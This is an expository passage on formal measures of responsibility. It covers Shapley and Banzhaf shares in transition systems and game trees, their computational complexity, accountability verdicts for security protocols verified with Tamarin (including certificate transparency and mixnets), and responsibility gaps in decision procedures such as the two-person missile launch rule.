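In the committee example, the Shapley value assigns Ann and Ben different values because it counts every set of changes that would have made a vote decisive. Mascle and colleagues apply it to transition systems to measure how much each component's choices affect whether the system meets its goal.

The method keeps the system fixed and varies who controls its states. We divide the states of a transition system among n agents. For each coalition C, one player controls the states of C and tries to achieve the goal, while an opponent controls all the other states and tries to prevent it. Exactly one of them has a winning strategy. The value v(C) is 1 if the first player has it and 0 if the opponent does.

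A switching pair (C, a) consists of a coalition C that cannot secure the goal and an agent a whose joining makes it able to. In symbols, v(C) = 0 and v(C ∪ {a}) = 1. The Shapley value of a adds up a weight for each of its switching pairs:

share(a) = Σ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n!, over all C such that (C, a) is a switching pair

If the agents join one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that the members of C join before a and everyone else joins after, because |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! of the n! possible orders have this form. An agent's share is therefore the probability that the coalition first becomes able to secure the goal when that agent joins.

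If the goal is possible but not inevitable, then in each order in which the agents can join a group, exactly one agent's joining makes the group able to guarantee the goal, and the shares add up to 1. If every run meets the goal, or none does, all the shares are 0. Replacing the goal by its opposite leaves the shares unchanged, so a signal box has the same share whether the goal is to keep two trains apart or to make them collide.

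### A server and a poisoned cup

In an example from Mascle and colleagues, a monitoring program tests a server, *sv*. After a correct answer, the program enters the state *ok*, where it can wait or start another check. After an incorrect answer, it passes through *fail* and tries again. The goal is for the program to make infinitely many checks and get only finitely many incorrect answers. Two states can prevent this, *sv* by answering incorrectly forever and *ok* by waiting forever. A coalition must control both to guarantee the goal, so each has a share of 1/2.

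Suppose the system also has a backup server, *sv′*, and the state *check* chooses which server to test. A coalition can secure the goal if it contains *ok* and at least two of *check*, *sv* and *sv′*. Two reliable servers are enough whichever one *check* picks, and one is enough if *check* keeps picking it. The state *fail* can be left out because it has only one exit. With the remaining four agents, a switching pair has weight 1/12 if C has two members and 1/4 if it has three.

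| Agent | Coalitions that succeed once it joins | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *ok* | {*check*, *sv*}, {*check*, *sv′*}, {*sv*, *sv′*}, {*check*, *sv*, *sv′*} | 3/12 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| *check* | {*ok*, *sv*}, {*ok*, *sv′*} | 2/12 = 1/6 |
| *sv* | {*ok*, *check*}, {*ok*, *sv′*} | 2/12 = 1/6 |
| *sv′* | {*ok*, *check*}, {*ok*, *sv*} | 2/12 = 1/6 |

All four agents need at least two partners, so a measure based on the smallest switching pair gives each of them 1/3. The Shapley value gives *ok* the largest share. Adding the backup cuts the first server's share from 1/2 to 1/6 but leaves the share of *ok* at 1/2, because a second server does not reduce the risk that the program stops checking.

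In the poisoned cup example, the groups that could have saved the king were WS, NS, ES and NEW. S needs only one partner, who can be any of the other three, while those three can save the king without S only if they all act together. If the four join in a random order, S makes the group able to save the king when S comes second or third. This has probability 1/2, so S's share is 1/2. The other three are interchangeable and split the remaining half, so each gets 1/6.

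These numbers are the same as for the server, but power is distributed differently. No coalition can keep the monitoring going without *ok*, whereas N, E and W can save the king without S. An engineer who wants to know whether a component is indispensable therefore has to check which coalitions can succeed without it.

### Shares in game trees

Baier, Funke and Majumdar calculate shares for game trees, which end after finitely many moves and can include chance events and hidden information. They determine which coalitions are responsible, give the value 1 to every coalition that contains a responsible one, and then compute Shapley values. They do this for forward responsibility, strategic backward responsibility and *causal* backward responsibility. The causal notion is passive responsibility applied to coalitions. A coalition is causally responsible if it had a strategy that would have prevented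 the outcome given the others' actual strategies, and no smaller part of it had one. The coalition need not have known this. For games translated from causal models, this is exactly the "but for" test, extended to groups.

Suppose one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. They could have been sure of sparing the prisoner only if all ten had acted together, so each has a strategic share of 1/10. The marksman with the live bullet has a causal share of 1. Chockler and Halpern's measures give the same figures, with a degree of blame of 1/10 for each marksman and a degree of responsibility of 1 for the one with the live bullet.

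In elections, causal shares differ from degrees of responsibility. In the 11–0 election, any six voters could have reversed the result by switching, so each of the eleven has a causal share of 1/11, compared with a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six who voted for the winner has a share of 1/6, compared with a degree of 1. In a 7–4 election, any two of the seven who voted for the winner could have reversed the result, and each of the seven has a share of 1/7. Baier, Funke and Majumdar print 1/4 for this case, which cannot be right because the seven equal shares must add up to 1.

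Suzy and Billy each get 1/2 of the responsibility for the broken bottle. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause, because the definition holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. Baier, Funke and Majumdar object that the miss was not anyone's decision, so it should not affect how responsibility is divided between agents. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot at the same person without knowing of each other, and argue that we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. That is a good reason to blame Suzy and Billy equally, but it does not show that Billy's rock broke the bottle, and Halpern and Pearl wanted to identify what broke it.

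Another of their examples has three accident victims who each need a helper, and four bystanders who arrive one after another. Only the first and third bystanders help, so one victim dies. Baier, Funke and Majumdar assign all the strategic responsibility to the fourth bystander, who knew that her help would save the last victim. By their own definition, however, the second and third are also jointly responsible, because when the second arrived, the two of them could have saved the remaining victims whatever the fourth did. The correct shares are 2/3 for the fourth and 1/6 each for the second and third, so the third bystander bears some responsibility although she helped.

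If the tree is written out in full and players never forget what they knew, a program can check in polynomial time whether a coalition is responsible in any of the three senses. Deciding whether an agent has a positive share is then in NP, because a program can guess a switching pair and check it. Computing the share is in #P.

### The cost of forward shares

For transition systems, Mascle and colleagues prove how the computational complexity depends on the goal. Besides the goals introduced earlier, they consider three kinds that depend on which states a run visits infinitely often. A Rabin goal lists pairs of sets of states, and a run meets it if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. A Streett goal is the negation of a Rabin goal. An Emerson–Lei goal is any combination of Büchi goals with "and", "or" and "not". Linear temporal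 logic (LTL) is the most expressive of the languages in the table. The class #P^NP contains counting problems in which checking each candidate may require answers to NP questions.

| Goal | Can this coalition secure it? | Has this agent a positive share? | How large is the share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, reachability, Büchi | P-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Parity | in both NP and coNP | NP-complete | #P-complete |
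| Rabin | NP-complete | Σ2-complete | #P^NP-complete |
| Streett | coNP-complete | Σ2-complete | #P^NP-complete |
| Emerson–Lei | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

In the last two rows, the final column refers to the question whether the share exceeds a given threshold.

For a Büchi goal, the hard part is finding the right coalition, since each game is easy to solve. The proof of NP-hardness turns a 3-SAT formula into a system where every state has an exit to a dead end, so a coalition can reach the goal only along a path whose states it controls. The path first passes through the clauses, and the coalition must control a literal (a variable or its negation) in each one. The path then passes through a state s, followed by either a "true" or a "false" state for each variable. Every literal also has a shortcut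 that bypasses s and leads to the later state that contradicts the literal.

The state s makes a difference only to a coalition that has a path through s and no shortcut around it. Such a coalition's "true" and "false" states agree with a literal in every clause, so they describe an assignment that satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment yields such a coalition. So s has a positive share exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Mascle and colleagues prove that computing the share is #P-hard by adapting the construction so that the share of s encodes the number of assignments that make exactly one literal true in each clause.

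Solving a game is harder with a Rabin goal. After guessing a switching pair, a program must still check that no strategy lets coalition C secure the goal alone, which adds a "for all" after the "exists". With an LTL goal, solving a single game already takes so much computation that trying every coalition does not raise the complexity class.

The number of agents usually affects running time more than the size of the system does. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* notes that for safety goals the obvious algorithm takes time exponential in the number of agents but only polynomial in the number of states. In its example, Alice, Bob and Charlie control seven railway switches. Alice can keep the train off a closed track by herself, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. A program has to consider 128 coalitions if it treats each switch as a separate agent, but only eight if the agents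 are the three controllers. In the second case, Alice's share of responsibility is 2/3, and Bob and Charlie have 1/6 each.

Mascle and colleagues also consider computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas describe the whole tree of possible futures instead of a single run. Here the players choose which optional transitions the system will have, and the result can depend on who chooses first. If the coalition chooses before its opponent, deciding whether an agent has a positive share is Σ3-complete. If the two choose simultaneously and may randomise, v(C) becomes the highest probability of success that C can guarantee, and an agent that has no share when the coalition chooses first may have a positive one.

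### Fixing what happened

Forward shares do not depend on what actually went wrong. To get backward shares, Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (2024), build the observed run into the game. For each coalition C, the states on the run that belong to C keep all their transitions, while those outside C keep only the transition that the run took. This means that only states in C can depart from the run.

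The run contains no information about the states it never visited. On the *pessimistic* reading, the opponent controls the unvisited states outside C. On the *optimistic* reading, all unvisited states help the coalition. The table applies both readings to Montana's clemency procedure and the poisoned canteen.

| What happened | Pessimistic shares | Optimistic shares |
|---|---|---|
| Board denies; prisoner stays | Board 1/2, Governor 1/2 | Board 1 |
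| Governor refuses; prisoner stays | Governor 1 | Governor 1 |
| E1 poisons, E2 leaves the canteen alone; traveller dies | E1 1/2, E2 1/2 | E1 1 |
| E1 poisons, E2 empties the canteen; traveller dies | E1 1/2, E2 1/2 | E1 1 |

The pessimistic shares give half of the responsibility to a Governor who never saw the petition. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues defend this kind of result with the example of a train that passes two switches and ends up on an unfinished line. The first switch could have sent the train towards a third switch instead, but this would have prevented the accident only if the third had then been set correctly. Baier and colleagues consider it natural for the first and third switches to share responsibility. The pessimistic shares of the three switches are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the optimistic shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

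The optimistic reading fits the judgement that the Board kept the man in prison, and it clears E2 when he leaves the canteen alone. But it also clears E2 when he empties the canteen, on the assumption that he would have left clean water alone. An investigator has little reason to assume this after watching E2 pour away what he thought was clean water.

Forward responsibility has no optimistic version. In such a version, the states outside the coalition would have no run to repeat, so they would all be free to help the coalition, and it would make no difference which states belonged to it.

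### When the unvisited states help

Baier, Klatt and colleagues extend the method from safety to other goals, again treating each state as an agent. They consider lasso-shaped runs that visit no state twice before the loop repeats.

| Goal | Optimistic: positive share? | Optimistic: how large? | Pessimistic: positive share? | Pessimistic: how large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | P | P | NP-complete | #P-complete |
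| Reachability | P | P | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Büchi | P | in #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Parity | in NP | in #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |

The pessimistic problems are as hard as the forward ones because a run may contain no useful information. We can turn any forward problem into a pessimistic one by adding a new starting state with two exits, one to the old starting state and one to immediate failure. If the observed run fails immediately, the checker still has to analyse the whole original system.

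On the optimistic reading, the opponent controls only states with a single remaining exit, so it has no choices to make and the checker only has to look for a path. If a coalition has a path to a reachability goal, that path cannot rejoin the observed run after the last coalition member on it, since it would then follow the run forever and miss the goal. The observed run reaches this member without anyone's help, so this member could have achieved the goal alone. A state therefore has a positive share exactly when it could have achieved the goal alone. If k states could have done so, each has a share of 1/k. A program only needs to test each state on the run once.

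This argument fails for Büchi goals. Suppose a robot is meant to visit its charger infinitely often, but it passes through rooms 1, 2 and 3, enters room 4 and stays there. From room 1 it could have gone to room 3 via the charger, and from room 3 it could have gone back to room 1. If only the choice in room 1 changes, the robot visits the charger once and ends up in room 4. If only the choice in room 3 changes, it circles through rooms 1, 2 and 3 without charging. Both choices have to change, so rooms 1 and 3 each have a share of 1/2.

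Baier, Klatt and colleagues prove that every minimal successful coalition with more than one member has this shape. The member that comes earliest on the run makes the only trip forward through a goal state. The others jump back to earlier points, and between jumps the system follows the observed run. Each of these others can jump back over some point that none of the rest can clear, since otherwise the coalition could do without it. To decide whether a state s has a positive share, their algorithm uses this shape as follows:

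1. If s is not on the run, the answer is no. If s could have achieved the goal alone, the answer is yes.
2. Test whether s can be the earliest member. For each possible latest member, collect s and the states after it up to that member. Leave out any state that could succeed alone or could itself make the trip through a goal state. If the collection can achieve the goal, the answer is yes.
3. Test whether s can be one of the members that jump back. For each choice of earliest member, latest member and point to clear, collect the states in the same way, but also leave out every state except s that could clear that point. If the collection can achieve the goal, the answer is yes.
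4. If no test succeeds, the answer is no.

The states left out are those that could replace s, so any collection that succeeds would fail without s. The number of collections to test for each s is at most cubic in the length of the run, whereas the number of possible coalitions is exponential.

The size of the share, however, depends on all the switching pairs. If a loop needs a backward jump at each of n stages, and either of two states could make each jump, there are 2^n minimal coalitions. Baier, Klatt and colleagues show that computing the size is in #P but do not prove that it is #P-hard.

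The algorithm does not work for parity goals because they can make some states harmful. A coalition may have to jump forward a second time to avoid passing through such a state repeatedly, but the algorithm looks for only one forward jump. Baier, Klatt and colleagues leave open whether another polynomial algorithm exists for deciding who has a positive optimistic share.

### Other weights and the question of fairness

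The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, as if each of the other agents tossed a coin to decide whether to join. With n agents, an agent's Banzhaf value is the number of its switching pairs divided by 2^(n−1).

| Case | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Ann 5/12, Ben and Cal 1/4 each, Dee 1/12 | Ann 5/8, Ben and Cal 3/8 each, Dee 1/8 |
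| Server with backup | *ok* 1/2, the others 1/6 each | *ok* 1/2, the others 1/4 each |
| Poisoned cup | S 1/2, the others 1/6 each | S 3/4, the others 1/4 each |

Both values rank Ann above Ben. The Banzhaf value also distinguishes the server from the cup, which have identical Shapley shares. But Banzhaf values need not add up to 1, and in these three cases they total 3/2, 5/4 and 3/2. They can also be very small. If ten states could each have prevented a failure alone on the optimistic reading, each has a Shapley share of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of 1/512, so the Banzhaf values total less than 2%.

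Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues define backward responsibility for any weights that depend only on coalition size. Choosing Shapley or Banzhaf weights does not change who has a positive share, because both give some weight to coalitions of every size.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar say they chose the Shapley value because it is familiar and canonical. Baier, Funke and colleagues also note that it is the only value satisfying a fairly simple set of axioms. Shapley's theorem uses four: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing, and an agent's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each.

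Whether these axioms are fair depends on what the shares are for. A fixed total suits a court dividing damages. It suits punishment much less well, since two people who commit a murder together do not normally serve half a sentence each. Switching to the Banzhaf value does not help, because if several assassins each fire a fatal shot, the victim would have survived only if all of them had held their fire, and each assassin's value halves with every additional assassin.

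Agents count as interchangeable here if they have the same power, whatever they did with it, so giving interchangeable agents equal shares is also less fair than it sounds. For example, the bystander who helped gets the same share as the one who walked past before her.

The shares also depend on what counts as one agent. In a variant of the train example, five parallel switches replace the third switch, and the first switch can send the train to any of them. If one controller operates all five, the pessimistic shares are still 1/6 for the first switch, 2/3 for the second and 1/6 for the controller. If each of the five is a separate agent, the first switch's share rises to 5/14 and the second's falls to 11/21, even though the tracks and the accident are the same.

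None of these papers claims a moral justification for the averaging. Baier, Funke and Majumdar warn against comparing values across plays or models, and Baier, Funke and colleagues suggest that the values may be meaningful only as a ranking. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues say that their notion involves no moral considerations, though others could use power indices to build a theory of blame, as Friedenberg and Halpern did in 2019.

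## Responsibility for breaking a security protocol

The checkers described so far read a complete run, but nobody has one after a breach of a security protocol, because each party sees only the messages it receives and dishonest parties can coordinate over secret channels. A protocol provides *accountability* for a security goal if, whenever a run violates the goal, a judge can name the parties whose deviation from the protocol caused the violation, and never blames an honest party. The judge must rely on evidence the protocol leaves behind, such as signatures and public logs. If that evidence is public, anyone can act as the judge.

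### Judges and punishments

*Accountability* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposed a general definition of accountability for protocols such as voting, auctions and contract signing. In this definition, a judge issues verdicts, which are logical statements about who is dishonest, such as "A is dishonest" or "A or B is dishonest". *Fairness* requires these statements to be true, so the judge never accuses an honest party. *Completeness* requires the judge to issue a verdict whenever the situation calls for one.

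Completeness is the difficult part because a judge cannot name everyone who departs from the protocol. Some departures are invisible and others are harmless. Küsters and colleagues therefore let the analyst write a policy that defines which situations require a verdict and how specific each verdict must be. They also prove that verifiability, the ability to check whether a run met its goal, is a restricted form of accountability.

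Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, define accountability in terms of punishment. A party is accountable for obeying a policy if, when it violates the policy, there is some chance that it is or could be punished, that is, left worse off than if it had complied. Nobody has to identify the violator. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder who misstates what the item is worth to her can lose by it and never gains. She can therefore be punished even if nobody knows that she lied. This makes the model useful for deterring violations, but not for finding out who caused one.

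### Causes of a violation

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, object that when parties misbehave jointly, a policy is incomplete, unfair or simply a restatement of the accountability mechanism. They replace it with a causal test. In their model, a single adversary can corrupt parties, which means that it learns their secret keys and can act in their names. A corrupted party may still follow the protocol perfectly. A set S of parties caused a violation if:

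1. the violation occurred and the parties in S deviated;
2. the same violation would still have occurred if all the other deviating parties had been honest; and
3. no smaller part of S meets the first two conditions.

The verdict lists every set of parties that jointly broke the protocol, and each set is an independent cause. For example, suppose any two of several keyholders can together reveal a secret. If A and B reveal one secret, and A and C reveal another in a separate session, the verdict is {{A, B}, {A, C}}.

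This test keeps the suspects' deviations and removes everyone else's to check whether the suspects were sufficient to cause the violation, whereas the usual "but for" test checks whether they were necessary. If two doctors each leak the same file, neither was necessary for the leak but each was sufficient, so both appear in the verdict. As with avoidable outcomes under the ability-based definition, every violation has at least one responsible set, provided the goal holds whenever all parties are honest.

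The correct verdict depends on the whole run, which the judge cannot see. Künnemann and colleagues therefore define a *verdict function*, which assigns a verdict to each kind of observation. The function provides accountability if it gives the correct verdict on every possible run of the protocol.

Sometimes no such function exists. In Whodunit, a small example from Künnemann and colleagues, S sends a value to A and to the judge J, and A forwards its copy to J. If J receives two different values, either A altered its copy or S sent two different values, and J cannot tell which. A judge in the style of Küsters and colleagues could still say "S or A is dishonest". Künnemann and colleagues require the actual cause, which J can identify if S signs the value and A has to forward the signature.

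### Turning accountability into lemmas

Künnemann and colleagues test accountability with Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. They describe protocols in SAPiC, a language that is translated into Tamarin's own. Tamarin represents messages as symbolic terms. In its model, the adversary controls the network, but nobody can break the cryptography. Users write lemmas to claim either that some run has a certain property or that all runs do.

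Their running example is a clinic where doctors sign requests for patients' files. A trusted monitor carries out and logs every properly signed request, even an exceptional one such as a request for another doctor's patient. The goal is that no exceptional request goes through. With one doctor, D, the verdict function returns {{D}} if the monitor carried out and logged an exceptional request with D's signature, and the empty verdict otherwise. It provides accountability if it meets seven conditions:

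- **Exhaustiveness:** every run falls under some case of the verdict function. Here, the "otherwise" case covers whatever is left.
- **Exclusiveness:** no run falls under two cases. The log either has an exceptional request with D's signature or it doesn't.
- **Sufficiency:** each set in a verdict can cause a violation alone. There must be a run in which the adversary corrupts only D and an exceptional request goes through.
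- **Verifiability:** the verdict is empty exactly when the goal holds. This would fail if the monitor could carry out an exceptional request without logging it.
- **Minimality:** no smaller part of a set in the verdict can cause a violation. An exceptional request must never go through while D is honest.
- **Uniqueness:** the adversary really has corrupted everyone the verdict names. This would fail if somebody could forge D's signature and so frame D.
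- **Completeness:** the verdict leaves out no set that belongs in it. This is trivial with one doctor. Suppose instead that any two of A, B and C can reveal a secret. If one case returns {{B, C}}, a case that returns {{A, B}, {A, C}} must include {B, C} as well.

Sufficiency requires that a certain kind of run exists, and most of the other conditions concern all runs. An ordinary protocol verifier can test both kinds of condition, and checking completeness only requires comparing the listed verdicts. Künnemann and colleagues prove that a verdict function in this form provides accountability exactly when all seven conditions hold, so a failed condition always means that the protocol or the verdict function has a real flaw.

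### Which alternatives count

These seven conditions allow any alternative run in which the adversary corrupts no additional parties. This can give the wrong verdict when a party that joined a conspiracy could also have acted alone. Suppose the clinic's monitor also accepts exceptional requests signed by both a doctor and the chief of medicine, and the two cause a violation by submitting one together. Since the doctor could have used the ordinary route alone, the smallest set that could have caused a violation contains only the doctor, and the chief escapes blame.

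Künnemann and colleagues offer a stricter rule, under which an alternative run counts only if the trusted parties take the same branches of their programs. Because the monitor took its two-signature branch, it must also do so in the alternatives, and the verdict becomes {{doctor, chief}}. The rule also handles a standard puzzle about causation, in which one person poisons a victim and another shoots him before the poison works. If any alternative counts, the verdict includes both the poisoner and the shooter, because each could have caused a death. Under the stricter rule, it includes only the shooter, because the alternatives must follow the branch in which the victim dies of a gunshot.

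To check this rule, Tamarin has to compare two runs, but its lemmas describe one at a time. The solution is to execute the protocol twice in a row within one long run and compare the two halves. The conditions also become more complicated. Morio and Künnemann (2020), in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, later found that the completeness condition in this version contradicted the definition of the verdict, and they replaced that condition.

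Tamarin found two accidental flaws in the first version of the clinic protocol within five seconds. One let the adversary pass off one type of message as another. The other let a corrupt party reuse a random number and so attach an approval to a different action. Either flaw could have led the judge to blame an honest party.

### Any number of participants

A verdict function of this kind lists every possible verdict by name, which is impossible if anyone can join the protocol. Bruni, Giustolisi and Schürmann (2017), in *Automated Analysis of Accountability*, had used a separate test for each party, but such tests cannot express joint responsibility. Künnemann and colleagues also found that, under these tests, someone could be blamed for violating a goal that nobody could violate.

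Morio and Künnemann generalise these tests to *case tests*, which describe a type of violation and leave blanks for the parties. Suppose a manager can leak customer data alone, while ordinary employees can do so only in pairs. Two case tests are enough:

- manager *m* leaked some data;
- employees *e* and *e′* leaked some data together.

The verdict contains every way to fill in the blanks that fits the run. If managers M1 and M2 each leaked data, and every pair of employees among E1, E2 and E3 leaked data together, the verdict is {{M1}, {M2}, {E1, E2}, {E1, E3}, {E2, E3}}. The same two tests work for a company of any size.

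Sufficiency is the hardest condition to check in this setting. For every run that matches a test, there must be another run with the same match in which the adversary corrupts only the parties named. Morio and Künnemann avoid comparing pairs of runs as follows:

1. Tamarin finds one run for each case test in which that test matches exactly once, no other test matches and the adversary corrupts nobody except the parties named.
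2. The analyst confirms that parties are interchangeable, so that exchanging their names in a possible run yields another possible run.
3. If M2 can leak data alone in the run from step 1, it follows that M1 can do so as well.

A simple check of the protocol's text can establish step 2, but this check is stricter than necessary, and Morio and Künnemann confirmed the step by hand in their case studies. Tamarin generates the remaining lemmas automatically, six for each case test and one for the whole set, however many parties take part.

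### Case studies

The table gives the main results of Künnemann and colleagues. Helping lemmas are intermediate claims that the user supplies to guide the prover.

| Protocol | Accountability | Lemmas | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whodunit without signatures | refuted | 16 | 395 s |
| Whodunit with signatures | proved | 8 | 112 s |
| Clinic with chief of medicine, corrected | proved | 17 | 3 s |
| Certificate transparency, extended model | proved | 21 | 50 s |
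| Certificate-status checking, trusted responder | proved | 7, plus 3 helping | 945 s |
| Certificate-status checking, untrusted responder | refuted | 7, plus 3 helping | 12 s |
| Accountable Algorithms, first repair | proved | 27, plus 1 helping | 5,792 s |
| Accountable Algorithms, second repair | proved | 27, plus 1 helping | 2,047 s |

The certificate-status protocol, OCSP stapling, lets a website attach a recent signed statement that its certificate has not been revoked. The protocol should guarantee that the website's secret key had not leaked before the time on the statement. The proof assumes that a website revokes its certificate whenever its key leaks, and that the responder who signs the statements is honest. A dishonest responder can vouch for a revoked certificate, and the judge then cannot detect the violation. Morio and Künnemann later analysed the protocol for any number of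 clients, websites and responders in about a second, mainly by modelling time more efficiently.

Joshua Kroll designed the Accountable Algorithms protocol for bodies such as tax authorities. The authority applies the same secret policy to everyone's data and publishes cryptographic evidence that it did so. In the original version, anyone could falsely accuse the authority. Künnemann and colleagues developed two fixes and proved that either one makes both the authority and its subjects accountable.

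The judge, however, needs outside information about whether each result was correct. If someone tampers with the log but the result is still correct, the judge must return an empty verdict. The authority can also stall the procedure without being named in any verdict, because the goal covers only claims that reach the judge after the authority has finished.

Morio and Künnemann applied case tests to mixnets, which make messages anonymous. Each server in a chain removes one layer of encryption from a batch of messages and shuffles them. A sender who kept the intermediate versions of their message can check whether each one appears in public and, if one is missing, accuse the server that should have produced it.

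Accountability holds for chains of up to five servers if the sender accuses only the first server that fails the check. If the sender accuses every server that fails, Tamarin finds an attack on any chain of two or more. In the attack, a dishonest server tampers with a message and the honest servers after it process the altered message correctly, but the sender accuses them too.

The table compares case tests with an explicit list of verdicts for the successful version.

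| Servers in the chain | Lemmas, case tests | Time, case tests | Lemmas, explicit list | Time, explicit list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 s | 7 | 7 s |
| 2 | 7 | 124 s | 17 | 133 s |
| 3 | 7 | 1,373 s | 46 | 2,146 s |
| 4 | 7 | 14,178 s | 149 | 23,827 s |
| 5 | 7 | 134,160 s | 544 | out of memory |

Case tests keep the number of lemmas constant, but each lemma gets harder to verify as the chain grows. Verification took more than 37 hours with five servers. The explicit version is also less general, because it covers only one session with named servers.

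Case tests helped much more with MixVote, a voting protocol that settles disputes about whether the authority recorded a ballot. With them, Tamarin proved 14 lemmas in six seconds for any number of servers, each running its own election. The explicit method took 2,721 seconds for three named servers and ran out of memory with four. The proof assumes honest voters, so it does not show that the judge could expose a voter who falsely accuses the authority.

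### Certificate transparency in detail

A browser connecting to a website relies on a certificate that states which cryptographic key belongs to the site. A certificate authority that signs a false certificate can help an attacker impersonate the site. Certificate transparency requires authorities to publish their certificates in public logs, where monitors can look for false ones. A log operator signs a promise to add each new certificate to the log usually within 24 hours, and browsers require promises for two different logs.

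The 2018 proof used a simplified model with one authority, one log and two honest auditors. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) built a much more detailed model in which the adversary can corrupt authorities, log operators and monitors. The goal is that the contents of every certificate a browser accepts are true. They assume that the monitor knows the truth about the websites it watches, as it would if it worked for their owners.

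The judge can name every authority that caused a violation if the logs and the monitor are honest. But a corrupt authority can sign a false certificate, and corrupt log operators can sign promises to log it and then hide the entry from the monitor. The browser accepts the certificate, but the monitor finds nothing, so the judge names no one despite the violation. Browsers accept seven or eight logs, depending on the browser, and an attacker needs only two, so users have to trust that no two of them are colluding.

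Treitz and Künnemann then test two proposed remedies:

- **Auditing.** Browsers send some of the certificates they receive to a monitor, along with the log operators' promises. Chrome does this for users who opt in. The judge can then hold authorities accountable even if the logs are dishonest, because the monitor has the false certificate itself.
- **Gossiping.** Browsers send the monitor only the signed summaries of the logs that they have seen. The monitor can catch an operator who shows different logs to different people. But without the certificate, it can't tell whether an authority also cheated, or even whether the missing certificate was false.

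The auditing guarantee covers only the certificates that browsers send. If a browser sends each certificate with probability p, and an attacker uses n false ones, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, an attacker who uses a hundred false certificates has a 63% chance of getting caught, but one who uses a single false certificate against a chosen victim has a 1% chance.

The monitor can also receive a false certificate and ignore it. Treitz and Künnemann show that signed receipts from the monitor would make it accountable too, but they present this as a demonstration rather than a worked-out proposal. Verifying all their models took about five hours. Three accountability lemmas and three helping lemmas needed some manual work.

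### Why a prover may never answer

Tamarin can analyse protocols without limiting the number of sessions, but the problem is then undecidable. This is because sessions can act as the steps of a computer program, each receiving the current state in an encrypted message and sending out the next one. If the protocol reveals a secret when the program stops, deciding whether the secret is safe means deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

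Tamarin may produce a proof, find an attack or run forever. Any proof or attack it finds is correct for the model. When it doesn't finish, users can supply helper lemmas or guide parts of the proof by hand, as Treitz and Künnemann did.

Limiting the number of sessions makes the standard problem decidable. Rusinowitch and Turuani proved in 2001 that deciding whether an attack on a secret exists is then NP-complete for the usual cryptographic operations. A program can guess the order of the messages and what the adversary sends, then check the guess in polynomial time. Accountability requires showing both that some runs exist and that others do not. Sufficiency requires a run that exists, while uniqueness, for example, requires that no run frames an honest party. Rusinowitch and Turuani's theorem does not directly cover every goal that Tamarin's users can write, and a proof for three sessions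 would not rule out an attack that needs four.

All these results assume unbreakable cryptography. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) instead brings accountability into universal composability, a framework that lets cryptographers prove parts of a protocol secure separately and reuse the proofs.

### Deviation and blame

A verdict that a party broke a protocol establishes much less than moral responsibility. In these models, corrupting a party means obtaining its keys, so a verdict does not distinguish a party that cheated from one whose keys were stolen. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates in its name. The tests would have identified DigiNotar as responsible, just as if it had sold the certificates itself. The tests also do not account for justification, so a doctor who opens another doctor's file to treat a heart attack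 gets the same verdict as one who opens it out of curiosity.

A verdict can leave out people who deserve blame. If B secretly tells A to attack and A does, everyone else sees exactly what they would have seen if A had acted alone. Künnemann and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden instigation makes accountability impossible if parties can choose their own ways of misbehaving. Their model excludes the problem by having one adversary control all dishonest parties. This is a common worst-case assumption for secrecy, but it means the model can't represent the difference between giving an order and following one.

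A causal verdict also leaves out the protocol's designers, because it covers only parties that deviate from the protocol. Kroll, in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, treats accountability as a relationship and argues that the creators, operators and controllers of a system must answer for its outcomes. If everyone follows a protocol that harms people, nobody has deviated, and the harm cannot count as a violation in the causal framework, because the goal has to hold whenever all parties are honest.

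A verdict that ignores motives can be defended as evidence for a later decision. Treitz and Künnemann leave punishment outside the protocol, and a judge who had to establish motives would need more than signatures and logs. Evidence and decision were also separate in Symantec's case. Public logs revealed that Symantec had issued false certificates, and Google then announced a plan in 2017 for Chrome to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

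## Which designs leave nobody responsible

People who write the rules of a procedure can look for responsibility voids before anyone uses it, by considering every run the rules allow.

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) represent a decision procedure as a tree. At each branching point, one or more agents act simultaneously, and their combined actions determine the next branch. Every path ends in Yes or No. They use the ability-based definition, so an ending is a void if no agent could have forced the opposite outcome at any point on the path.

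The first example is the two-person rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both.

| What happened | Who could have forced the opposite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President gives no order; no launch | nobody | void |
| President gives the order, but at least one officer does not turn the key; no launch | nobody | void |
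| President gives the order and both officers turn their keys; launch | President and both officers | diffusion |

Suppose an enemy has attacked and the missiles stay in their silos. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, because either officer might have refused the order. Neither officer could have guaranteed a launch even after the order, because the other might have refused.

### One person who can decide either way

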